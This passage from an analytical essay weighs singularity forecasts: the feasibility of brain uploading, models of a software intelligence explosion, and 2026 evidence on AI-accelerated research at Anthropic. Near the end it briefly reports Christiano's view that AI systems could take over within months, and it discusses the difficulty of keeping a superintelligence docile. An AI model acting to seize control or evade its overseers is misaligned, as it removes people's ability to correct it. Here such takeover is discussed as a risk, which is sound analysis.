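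This is partly because the wiring diagram leaves things out. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable* makes a similar point about the field as a whole, arguing that as the maps grow, it becomes clearer that understanding a brain takes much more than mapping it.

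The worm's history is good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough, but weaker evidence that nobody will ever find out what else is needed. For most of those forty years, researchers couldn't control single neurons with light or follow many of them in a moving animal, and they still haven't recorded 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once.

People in the field agree with the critics that it is unclear which biological details brain emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues, who would like emulation to succeed, call this question "central" and "unresolved". The details they think might be needed include direct electrical junctions between neurons, particular proteins, hormones and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells).

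Horgan made the same complaint years earlier, writing that neuroscientists don't know "what to include in a simulation and what to leave out". He thought a more basic problem was that nobody knows how brains encode information. A computer uses one fixed code, whereas a brain may use many neural codes that change with experience. Horgan compared the simulations of his day to neuroscientists' plastic desk models of the brain, which have all the parts but do nothing. He also noted that those simulations had no senses and no way to act, which is no longer true of the best fly models.

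Jones argues that the right level of detail might not exist. Engineers design a computer's transistors so that only ones and zeros matter, so anybody can copy a program without tracking each electron. But "no-one designed a brain", he writes, so there is no reason to expect a simple layer of logic on top of the molecules. Without one, an emulation would have to track the molecules themselves, which he thinks no conceivable computer could do for a whole brain.

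Evolution has produced at least one clean code, though. Genes are written in four chemical letters, and a biologist can copy a gene's sequence without recording the position of every atom. Brains also tolerate a lot of molecular disturbance. People stay recognizably themselves through fevers, coffee and the constant replacement of the proteins in their cells, so much of the molecular detail can't be essential. Jones is right that nobody has shown how to separate the essential detail from the rest, but his argument requires the stronger claim that they can't be separated.

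Adam Becker objects that brains are not computers. A program can move to a new machine because engineers keep software separate from hardware. In a brain, learning changes the connections themselves, so there is no separate program to move. This is a good objection to the word "uploading", but a weaker one to whole brain emulation, which treats the brain as a physical system and calculates what each part will do next. Weather models work the same way, although the weather isn't a computer and runs no program.

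### What the running models can do

The most impressive model so far, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, is based on the fly map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, fires when it reaches a threshold and then resets. The map supplies the connections and the number of contacts between each pair of neurons. Another program predicted from the images whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Thresholds and timing are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

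Shiu's team adjusted a single number, the strength of one synapse, until the simulated sugar sensors made a motor neuron in the feeding circuit respond about as strongly as it should. They then tested 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, many of them by switching neurons on or off in living flies, and 91 per cent were correct. Shiu co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues that gives this figure, so it isn't an outside assessment. The result still counts against Jones, because a model that ignores nearly all molecular detail predicted a good deal of what real neurons do. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed routines, and a mind that learns may depend on much that the model leaves out.

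In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a virtual body and announced, "We uploaded a fruit fly." In its video the fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from Shiu's paper and that the company hadn't released the link to the body, which was the new part. It also reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

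*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука (Troitsky Variant), points out that only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts came from measurements of a real fly. The map doesn't record how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it.

The word "uploaded" also suggests that a particular fly now lives in the computer. The fly that supplied the map died before anyone scanned her brain, and researchers tested the model on other flies, so the tests could not show that the model kept anything she had learned. Eon may have built a good model of how flies in general feed and groom, which would be a real achievement, but someone who hopes to survive as an upload needs it to keep what they have learned, and nobody tested for that.

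Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. A Chinese team ran one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, at least 65 times slower than real time. They set the connections by statistical rules, using brain scans in which each point covers a block of tissue three millimetres wide, with nearly two million neurons on average. The model's overall activity matched the brain scans fairly well, but the model does not contain a person's memories.

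The same is true of the simulated mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, that a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* explains that the biological details came from general databases of cell types and connections. In November 2026 Stanford researchers announced a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they will train it on data they intend to collect over five years, and that its usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. Large computers can now run a model the size of a human brain, but no one yet knows what details it should contain.

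### Whether physics allows an exact copy

Copying a brain precisely enough may also be impossible, however good the equipment. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, treats this as an open question in physics. According to the no-cloning theorem, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum events in the brain grow until they determine whether a neuron fires, a scanner that left the brain intact might be unable to collect enough information to predict what a person will do, or even to give reliable odds. Aaronson argues that known physics is consistent with either answer and that future experiments could decide between them.

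Aaronson's standard is stricter than most people who want to be uploaded would need. A woman doesn't become somebody else because a random event in her brain makes her choose tea instead of coffee, and an upload that sometimes chose differently could still have her memories and her temper. Aaronson also considers the evidence overwhelming that brains store information in the ordinary, classical way at the scale neuroscientists usually study. If so, it could be possible to copy a person's memories without being able to reproduce their exact choices.

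He has little sympathy with people who dismiss uploading as crazy. He calls singularitarians "the scientific conservatives" about what the laws of physics allow in principle, because they only take the standard view of the brain to its conclusion. Anyone who says that copying a mind is impossible has to explain what in the physical world prevents it. This challenges Jones's claim that the obstacles are insurmountable, but it doesn't affect the mastery argument, which concerns what people know how to do and by when.

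Aaronson also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building a machine that behaves like a person. Quantum limits might make the copy impossible but still allow such a machine, and Good's ultraintelligent machine does not have to be a copy of anyone.

### How anyone would know that it worked

In small animals, researchers can compare a brain model with recordings from living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that such recordings will never be possible for a whole human brain. Light doesn't penetrate far enough into brain tissue, and the methods that make an animal's neurons glow when they fire require genetic engineering. Researchers would therefore have to test a human upload mostly by what it said and did.

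That evidence could easily mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

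One practical test of mind uploading would be for a volunteer to write down a hundred memories that appear in no diary or database and seal the list in an envelope before the scan. If the upload then described most of them correctly, that would be hard to explain unless the scan had captured her memory. The test would reveal less about her character. Because the scan destroys the brain, and the first volunteers would have to agree to it before anyone had passed the test, they would probably be people who were already dying.

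Passing would not settle whether the upload was conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test in which surgeons replace part of a person's brain with a chip and ask the person whether any experience has disappeared. If the patient reported a loss that no better chip could repair, that would be evidence that chips of that kind can't support consciousness. A report that nothing had changed would be harder to interpret, because a patient whose chip copied the neurons' signals perfectly would say the same thing whether or not any experience had disappeared.

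The upload might also be conscious but be a different person. Gubrud quotes Patrick Hopkins, a transhumanist philosopher who told a transhumanist conference that uploading "will not preserve personal identity". In Hopkins's view, uploading makes a copy and the original dies. He argued that people who speak of transferring a mind treat it as a kind of soul, although they call themselves materialists.

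Moravec tried to avoid this by imagining a robot surgeon who replaces a few neurons at a time with simulated ones while the patient stays awake. He thought the patient would notice no difference and end up in the machine. Gubrud answers that someone killed instantly by a bomb doesn't notice anything either, so noticing nothing doesn't prove survival. Unlike the bomb victim, Moravec's patient keeps talking throughout, but so would a good simulation, and an upload that remembered expecting to survive would sincerely report that it had.

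No measurement of the upload could settle whether it is the same person, because people who disagree about identity could agree on every measurement. Step 4 is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to live forever by uploading, the hope that Proudfoot compares to religious faith. It matters much less to someone who only wants capable researchers running on fast computers, since the researchers' work would show whether the emulation was any good.

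### The reply that copying needs less understanding than designing

Sandberg and Bostrom answered part of the mastery argument in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They argued that someone could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, if they had a complete record of its low-level parts and knew the rules by which those parts affect one another from moment to moment.

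There is a good answer to Horgan's point about the neural code. A model that reproduces what the neurons do will use whatever code they use, even if nobody has deciphered it, so brain emulation could succeed long before neuroscience explains the mind.

However, the scribe has to know to copy the ink and ignore the coffee stains. Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their reply that some level of detail is enough and that researchers will know the rules at that level, so they concede a smaller version of step 2. To settle which level is enough, Zanichelli and colleagues propose studying worms, fish and flies, collecting every kind of data from the same animal and finding out which kinds a model can do without.

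People who copied a brain without understanding it would also struggle to fix a copy that failed. If an emulated brain had a seizure, its makers would have to guess whether they had left out a protein, set a threshold wrongly or lost part of the wiring. Even a model that appears to work can be wrong, because quite different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar overall activity. The reply that a brain could be copied without being understood lowers the amount of knowledge uploading requires, but it gives no reason to expect that knowledge by a particular year.

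The roadmap is hard to accuse of overstating what we know, because it sets out the assumptions it depends on. The Asimov Press essay makes a stronger claim. Its author now finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, and expects this within the next few decades. That forecast rests mainly on faster and cheaper mapping. The essay also says that nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality and consciousness.

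### The reply that AI will do the work

Kurzweil lists "We don't understand the brain" among the criticisms he answers in *The Singularity Is Near*. One of his arguments is that the human genome contains only a modest amount of information, so the brain's design can't be as complicated as the finished brain looks. This may be right about the design. But a genome guides the growth of a brain inside a body, and it contains none of what the person later learns. Identical twins, for example, share a genome but have different memories. Uploading has to capture the results of a whole life, and the genome's small size does little to make that easier.

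Kurzweil's more important reply is that people won't have to do the work themselves. He expects human-level AI by 2029, which would give machines sixteen years before 2045 to study the brain faster than people can. The idea has some basis, since AI already does much of the tracing and proofreading that makes connectomes affordable.

But anyone who gives this reply concedes that people lack the mastery and won't soon acquire it on their own. The reply also makes the date for uploading depend on how fast AI could improve itself. Suppose someone gives even odds that superhuman AI arrives in time, even odds that such an AI could then work out how to upload people before 2045, and even odds that it would then do so. The chance of uploading by 2045 is then one in eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who defends the date this way has to multiply probabilities like these.

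A faster mind would still need data. Thinking alone wouldn't make brain tissue transparent, and experiments on how memories last for years would take years unless someone found a shortcut, though such a mind might find many. Vinge argued that people can't predict what minds far beyond their own will do, and that argument also applies to the prediction that such minds will upload everyone.

The reply also replaces the assumption that people will master the brain with the assumption that somebody will master a superintelligence. People would have to get a machine much more intelligent than themselves to work on keeping them alive, and to do it in the way they meant. Good attached a similar condition to his last invention, which would help people only if it was docile enough.

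### A singularity forecast without uploading

Good's argument and Vinge's forecast do not require copying a mind, so they would be no weaker if uploading turned out to be impossible. The same is true of the fear that superhuman AI will kill everyone.

If the mastery argument is right, Chalmers would lose some support for his first premise. But the argument is much weaker against an emulation that only has to act intelligently, at some point in the coming centuries, than against a personal upload by 2045. Today's AI systems also support that premise, and they don't depend on connectomes.

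The economist Robin Hanson depends much more on uploading, because he has described in detail a world in which emulations of human minds do all the work in city-sized computing centres. Kurzweil would be somewhere in between. Without uploading, he could keep his dates for machine intelligence and for a merger with machines through implants, and he could still hope that medicine will outrun ageing, but he would have to give up backup copies of minds and life without a body.

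Those parts were also the most familiar to scholars of religion. Without uploading, Geraci would have no close counterpart to the purified bodies of ancient apocalypticism, and the singularity would offer individuals much less protection from death. The remaining forecast is mainly about what machines will be able to do, and whether it comes true depends far more on AI research than on brain research.

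## The technical arguments about takeoff speed

Economists and AI researchers argue about takeoff speed mostly in terms of how much faster research goes when machines do more of it and how much harder each further improvement is to find. A modeller who hopes to live forever or owns shares in an AI company may pick numbers that favour the answer he wants, but anyone can check those numbers against the evidence and rerun the model with different ones without knowing his motives.

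### From Yudkowsky to Forethought

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment: how much additional intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

In 2013, nobody had measurements of machines improving their own intelligence, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, chess programs and economic growth. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans developed science and chimpanzees did not. He took this as a sign that the returns to intelligence don't fall steeply. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quotes his conclusion that the explosion would last "months or years, or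 days or seconds".

Christiano replied to arguments of this kind in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so the sudden jump in humans' ability is weak evidence about engineers who aim at useful abilities from the start. He added that engineers seldom build something brilliant without first building something fairly good. If fairly good AI is valuable, companies will already be using it, and the economy will have sped up, before the best systems arrive.

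Christiano proposed a testable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent. Even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown on record.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a much more detailed model of the period in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it. In the model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, investors respond by buying more chips, and research on both chips and software speeds up. He thought there was about an even chance that this period would last less than three years.

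Davidson then moved to Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its 2025 papers focus on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can run better software on its existing chips, so this feedback loop could be the fastest. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that such an explosion was plausible, and Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate its size.

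Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "From AGI to Superintelligence", the second chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

### A model of self-improving software

The simplest version of the model has one variable, *S*, the efficiency of AI software. If *S* doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips never changes. Two numbers then determine what happens:

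- λ is the return to research effort. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^λ. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *S* divides the pace of further discovery by 2^β.

Research effort is proportional to *S*, so the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or *r*. Researchers try to measure *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The growth rate of *S* rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* equals 1, which makes growth exponential, and falls if *r* is below 1.

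In this model each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5.

| λ | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 29 per cent shorter | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7 per cent shorter | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
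| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 5 years | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7 per cent longer | 7 years | Never |

When λ is 0.6, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2, and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 90 months, so the equation gives an infinite value of *S* after about 7.5 years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Kurzweil's exponential curves never produce. When λ is 0.4, the doublings take 6 months, then 6.4, then 6.9. Software keeps improving without limit, but more and more slowly.

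Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If the first doubling takes six months, all ten take 3.7 years when *r* is 1.2 and 7 years when *r* is 0.8, so the fizzle takes less than twice as long as the explosion to reach this point. The length of the first doubling matters more. If it were one month, software with an *r* of only 0.8 would improve a thousandfold in 14 months, sooner than software with an *r* of 2 and a first doubling of six months.

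No real process reaches infinity. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, and no program will make a pocket calculator think like a human expert. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more generally that every feedback loop eventually meets some limiting factor, so its growth follows an S-curve. The equation must therefore stop describing the software within the 7.5 years given in the table.

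### How far and how fast

Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling to the model. Each time software doubles, they subtract a fixed amount from *r*, so that *r* reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. They start with AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this AI's software would still be 6 to 16 powers of ten below the ceiling.

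To get this figure, they suppose that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in thirty years of learning, and that training such an AI would take around 10^28. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that training could become between a hundred and a million times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then allow for a further gain of 10^4 to 10^10 because the brain is not an ideal learner either. It gets little data, spends much of its time on irrelevant subjects and sends signals slowly. They admit that much of this is guesswork.

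They also expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI takes over the research, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about 11 days. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Their model is much less dramatic than Aschenbrenner's forecast but does not rule it out.

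The initial jump contributes far more to this result than the loop does. With the median values in their equations, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after eight doublings, by which time each doubling takes only 14 per cent less time than the first. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, up from four times a year before, but almost all of the increase comes from the jump. Someone who rejects the claim that *r* is above 1 could therefore still expect very fast software progress that year.

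### Estimates of *r*

The best historical data that Davidson and Houlden found concern programs that recognize images. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the efficiency of training such programs had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted this figure in five steps:

1. More efficient training also gives a company more capable models, which they count as worth another doubling. This raises *r* from 1.4 to 2.8.
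2. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
3. Computing power for experiments would no longer grow, which lowers it to about 3.
4. Researchers would have no new scales of hardware on which to find easy improvements, which lowers it to about 1.7.
5. Software would be closer to its limits by 2030, which lowers it to about 1.2.

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median. The final figure is close to the measured one only because large adjustments in opposite directions almost cancel out. Rejecting the first step would halve every later figure and leave a final one of about 0.6, which means that progress would slow from the start.

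Another way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for both. One estimate is that the algorithms for the main training run become three times as efficient each year (about 1.6 doublings). Another is that all the software together becomes ten times as efficient (about 3.3 doublings). Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year (1 to 1.6 doublings), which gives an *r* between 1 and 3.3. If research effort grew as fast as the total number of chips, about 3.3-fold a year, the lowest estimate would fall to about 0.9.

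Better company records would narrow this range, but the more basic weakness of historical data is that staff, chips and software have all grown together, whereas the model is used to predict what would happen if AI labour grew and the number of chips did not. This is a good reason to run the kind of experiments that *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for. A company could, for example, give several similar teams the same number of AI researchers but very different amounts of computing power, and compare how much each team improves a training algorithm.

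### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's "Against the singularity hypothesis" makes the most systematic case for slowness. He first argues that predicting that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate over a long period is an extraordinary claim, so it needs very good evidence. He then gives reasons to expect the opposite, most importantly that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

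This is evidence that β is well above zero for chips, and most people who expect an explosion accept that it is above zero for software too. They reply, as they do to the decline in research productivity that Fisher and Severini cite, that AI would supply the extra researchers. The chip figure therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but people who expect one can't dismiss the figure, because their argument requires the extra researchers to more than make up for the harder problems.

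Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in fields such as chess. This argument is important, but it depends on how performance is measured. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to that of a fixed opponent grows exponentially.

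In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the same difficulty about intelligence, noting that exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. The returns model avoids part of this problem because *S* measures useful work per chip. But Davidson and Houlden count a smarter AI as some number of additional copies, and nobody knows what that number should be. A thousand average mathematicians, for example, may never prove a theorem that one outstanding mathematician would.

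Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake" in 2011. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge and complicated theories they need. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress towards understanding human cognition, and therefore towards machines that match people.

AI has since advanced in a way that mostly avoids this problem. Language models learned to write and program from large amounts of data, although nobody had a detailed theory of how people do either. The brake may still slow AI research, since engineers will presumably run out of improvements they can make without understanding why their systems work. This is another reason to expect a high β rather than a separate obstacle.

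### Speed, intelligence and self-improvement

Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but doubted that they would then improve explosively. He adapted an idea of Vinge's to argue that speed alone doesn't make a mind more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a good objection to arguments that rely only on faster chips. It is weaker against arguments for a feedback loop that starts with AI as good as human researchers, because a person who thought thirty times as fast would get a lot more research done.

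Another argument, which Walsh considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. People find it much easier to get better at a particular skill than to get better at learning. In 2016 Walsh could say that deep learning had become excellent at recognizing speech but had not improved deep learning at all. Human researchers had made every improvement to the algorithms.

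That was true then, but AI systems now write much of the code for AI research and propose some of the ideas. The distinction still matters because the loop needs AI that is good at AI research specifically, and impressive results in another subject are only indirect evidence of that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees that the gap is large. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes him in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion* (2026) as arguing that AI research is "surprisingly similar" to the mathematics at which AI already excels, where persistence turns up many easy results that people had missed. But mathematicians can usually check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea for a better training method may take weeks of computing.

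Walsh also argued that some problems are so hard that even exponentially growing computing power makes little difference. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems. But people face these limits too, and they still do research by using good approximations. A machine could be far better than people at designing AI without solving any provably unsolvable problem.

### Thinkism and the need for experiments

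Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In his 2008 essay of that name, he argued that even a vastly superhuman mind couldn't work out how to stop ageing by reading everything written about it. It would need experiments, and experiments on living cells and bodies take time. He therefore expected the benefits that Kurzweil promises from great intelligence to come much more slowly than Kurzweil thinks.

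Kelly is right about medicine, but his argument is weakest for software. Researchers test a new algorithm by running it on a computer, so faster chips and better programs speed up the experiment as well as the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly, because in other fields good data are scarcer and answers are harder to check. Good's loop could then run for a while without producing the cures that Kurzweil expects.

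Software experiments need computing power, though, and this may be the most serious obstacle to a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and the rest for the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers grew 900-fold but the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have one nine-hundredth as much computing power for testing ideas.

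Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume a moderate degree of substitution, under which 30 copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up software progress about fifteenfold. If researchers could make no further progress without more experiments, the same increase in research labour would barely speed it up. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the degree of substitution from changes in the relative price of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

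People who expect a fast takeoff reply that researchers with less computing power would choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers estimated that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent. This is some evidence that experiments are less of a bottleneck than they seem. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced, and a tenfold cut is far smaller than a 900-fold one.

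There are also limits on how much researchers can achieve by working at the same time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster, argues that large groups of AI agents solve many problems faster but are much less helpful on problems that are too hard for any one of them. He says that in current experiments these gains often shrink far more quickly as the group grows than models of an explosion assume. In the returns model, this would mean a lower λ.

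In the introduction to his blog essay, Smith mentions a possible counterexample. Many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If they are right, a large group can sometimes succeed on a very hard problem. But one success doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, since a single copy of the same model might have solved the problem with more time.

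### What companies measured in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The figure was 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast the company progresses. Claude could lead a quarter of the research and save little time if people still had to do the slowest parts. At that point, Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

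Cunningham and colleagues published their paper the same month. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues without any growth in staff or chips, multiplies three quantities:

- the return to research, which is *r*;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

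If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure was 9 per cent, which would double productivity about every eight points rather than the roughly five required.

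They concluded that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way, but that the loop appeared to be getting stronger. Naam was more sceptical that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Careful people using public data reached these very different estimates, so the data evidently don't determine the answer.

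Also in September, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI development. The group includes both prominent critics of the AI companies and people who work for them. The paper reported tentative extrapolations that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. However, these extrapolations concern the length of tasks AI can complete, and AI could complete such projects without progress accelerating much.

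The most important evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR, where Cunningham works, is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

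METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and, with much less certainty, attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

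The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone could still argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump in the spring and no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

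METR itself noted that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other tasks. It added that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look fast. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

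### Whether a doubled pace is the start of an explosion

METR's finding is better evidence about the initial jump than about *r*. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, a company would still make two years of progress in one, as Anthropic apparently did, but its pace would not keep rising. To show that acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would need to find that the pace keeps rising even after they remove the effects of new staff and chips, both of which Anthropic has been adding.

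The finding does count against the idea that bottlenecks would make AI almost useless for speeding up AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. If computing power contributed as much as before, software progress must have roughly tripled for the total to double. That is more than the smallest increase they considered for AI that does all the research, even though people at Anthropic still do much of it. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and Houlden used an earlier baseline and measured software differently.

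The employees' answers fit this calculation well. In Davidson and Houlden's model, making every researcher think twelve times as fast speeds up software progress by the square root of twelve, or about three and a half times. The poll is too unreliable to confirm the model, but it shows that a very large gain for each employee and a modest gain for the company can both be real. We would expect this difference if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

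Even an acceleration that sustains itself for a while could stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some parts of the process much faster than others. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one step but couldn't improve the other, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. While the first step was rapidly improving, though, progress might look much like the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

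METR looked for such obstacles and saw no evidence of any that would block further progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and had little confidence in its conclusion. Smith also mentions an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their finding is compatible with METR's, since a company can move faster while paying more for each step, though it could not do so indefinitely unless its income also grew.

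Many forecasters changed their minds after the November report. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise is evidence that they weren't simply finding what they expected. Mowshowitz thought they should have believed the companies' earlier statements. He put the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

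Christiano, whose 2018 essay made the best-known case for a slow takeoff, was among those who spoke about the report. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants the companies to pause until they have much better alignment and security. Part of his old view has held up, because fairly good AI did become valuable and widespread before anything better arrived. But world output has not come close to doubling over any four-year period. If AI becomes as powerful in 2027 as he now fears, the slow takeoff he defined in 2018 will probably not have happened first.

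## What the critiques and the takeoff models can show about each other

A sociological critique of people who forecast the singularity bears on a forecast only where the forecast relies on their judgement. Suppose the sociologists are right that these people want a substitute for heaven, that their employers profit from the forecast, and that their friends all agree with them. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before would be no less reliable, unless one of these influences had affected how somebody collected or analysed the data.

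### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is true or false from its origin. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, illustrates it with the early Greek thinker Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies only because they were human themselves. But even if he was right about that, the gods could still look human.

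Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the name "genetic fallacy" in 1934. Four years later, in a book he wrote in exile in Istanbul, Hans Reichenbach separated the question of how someone arrived at a theory from the question of whether it is justified. He seems to have had a political reason, since the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

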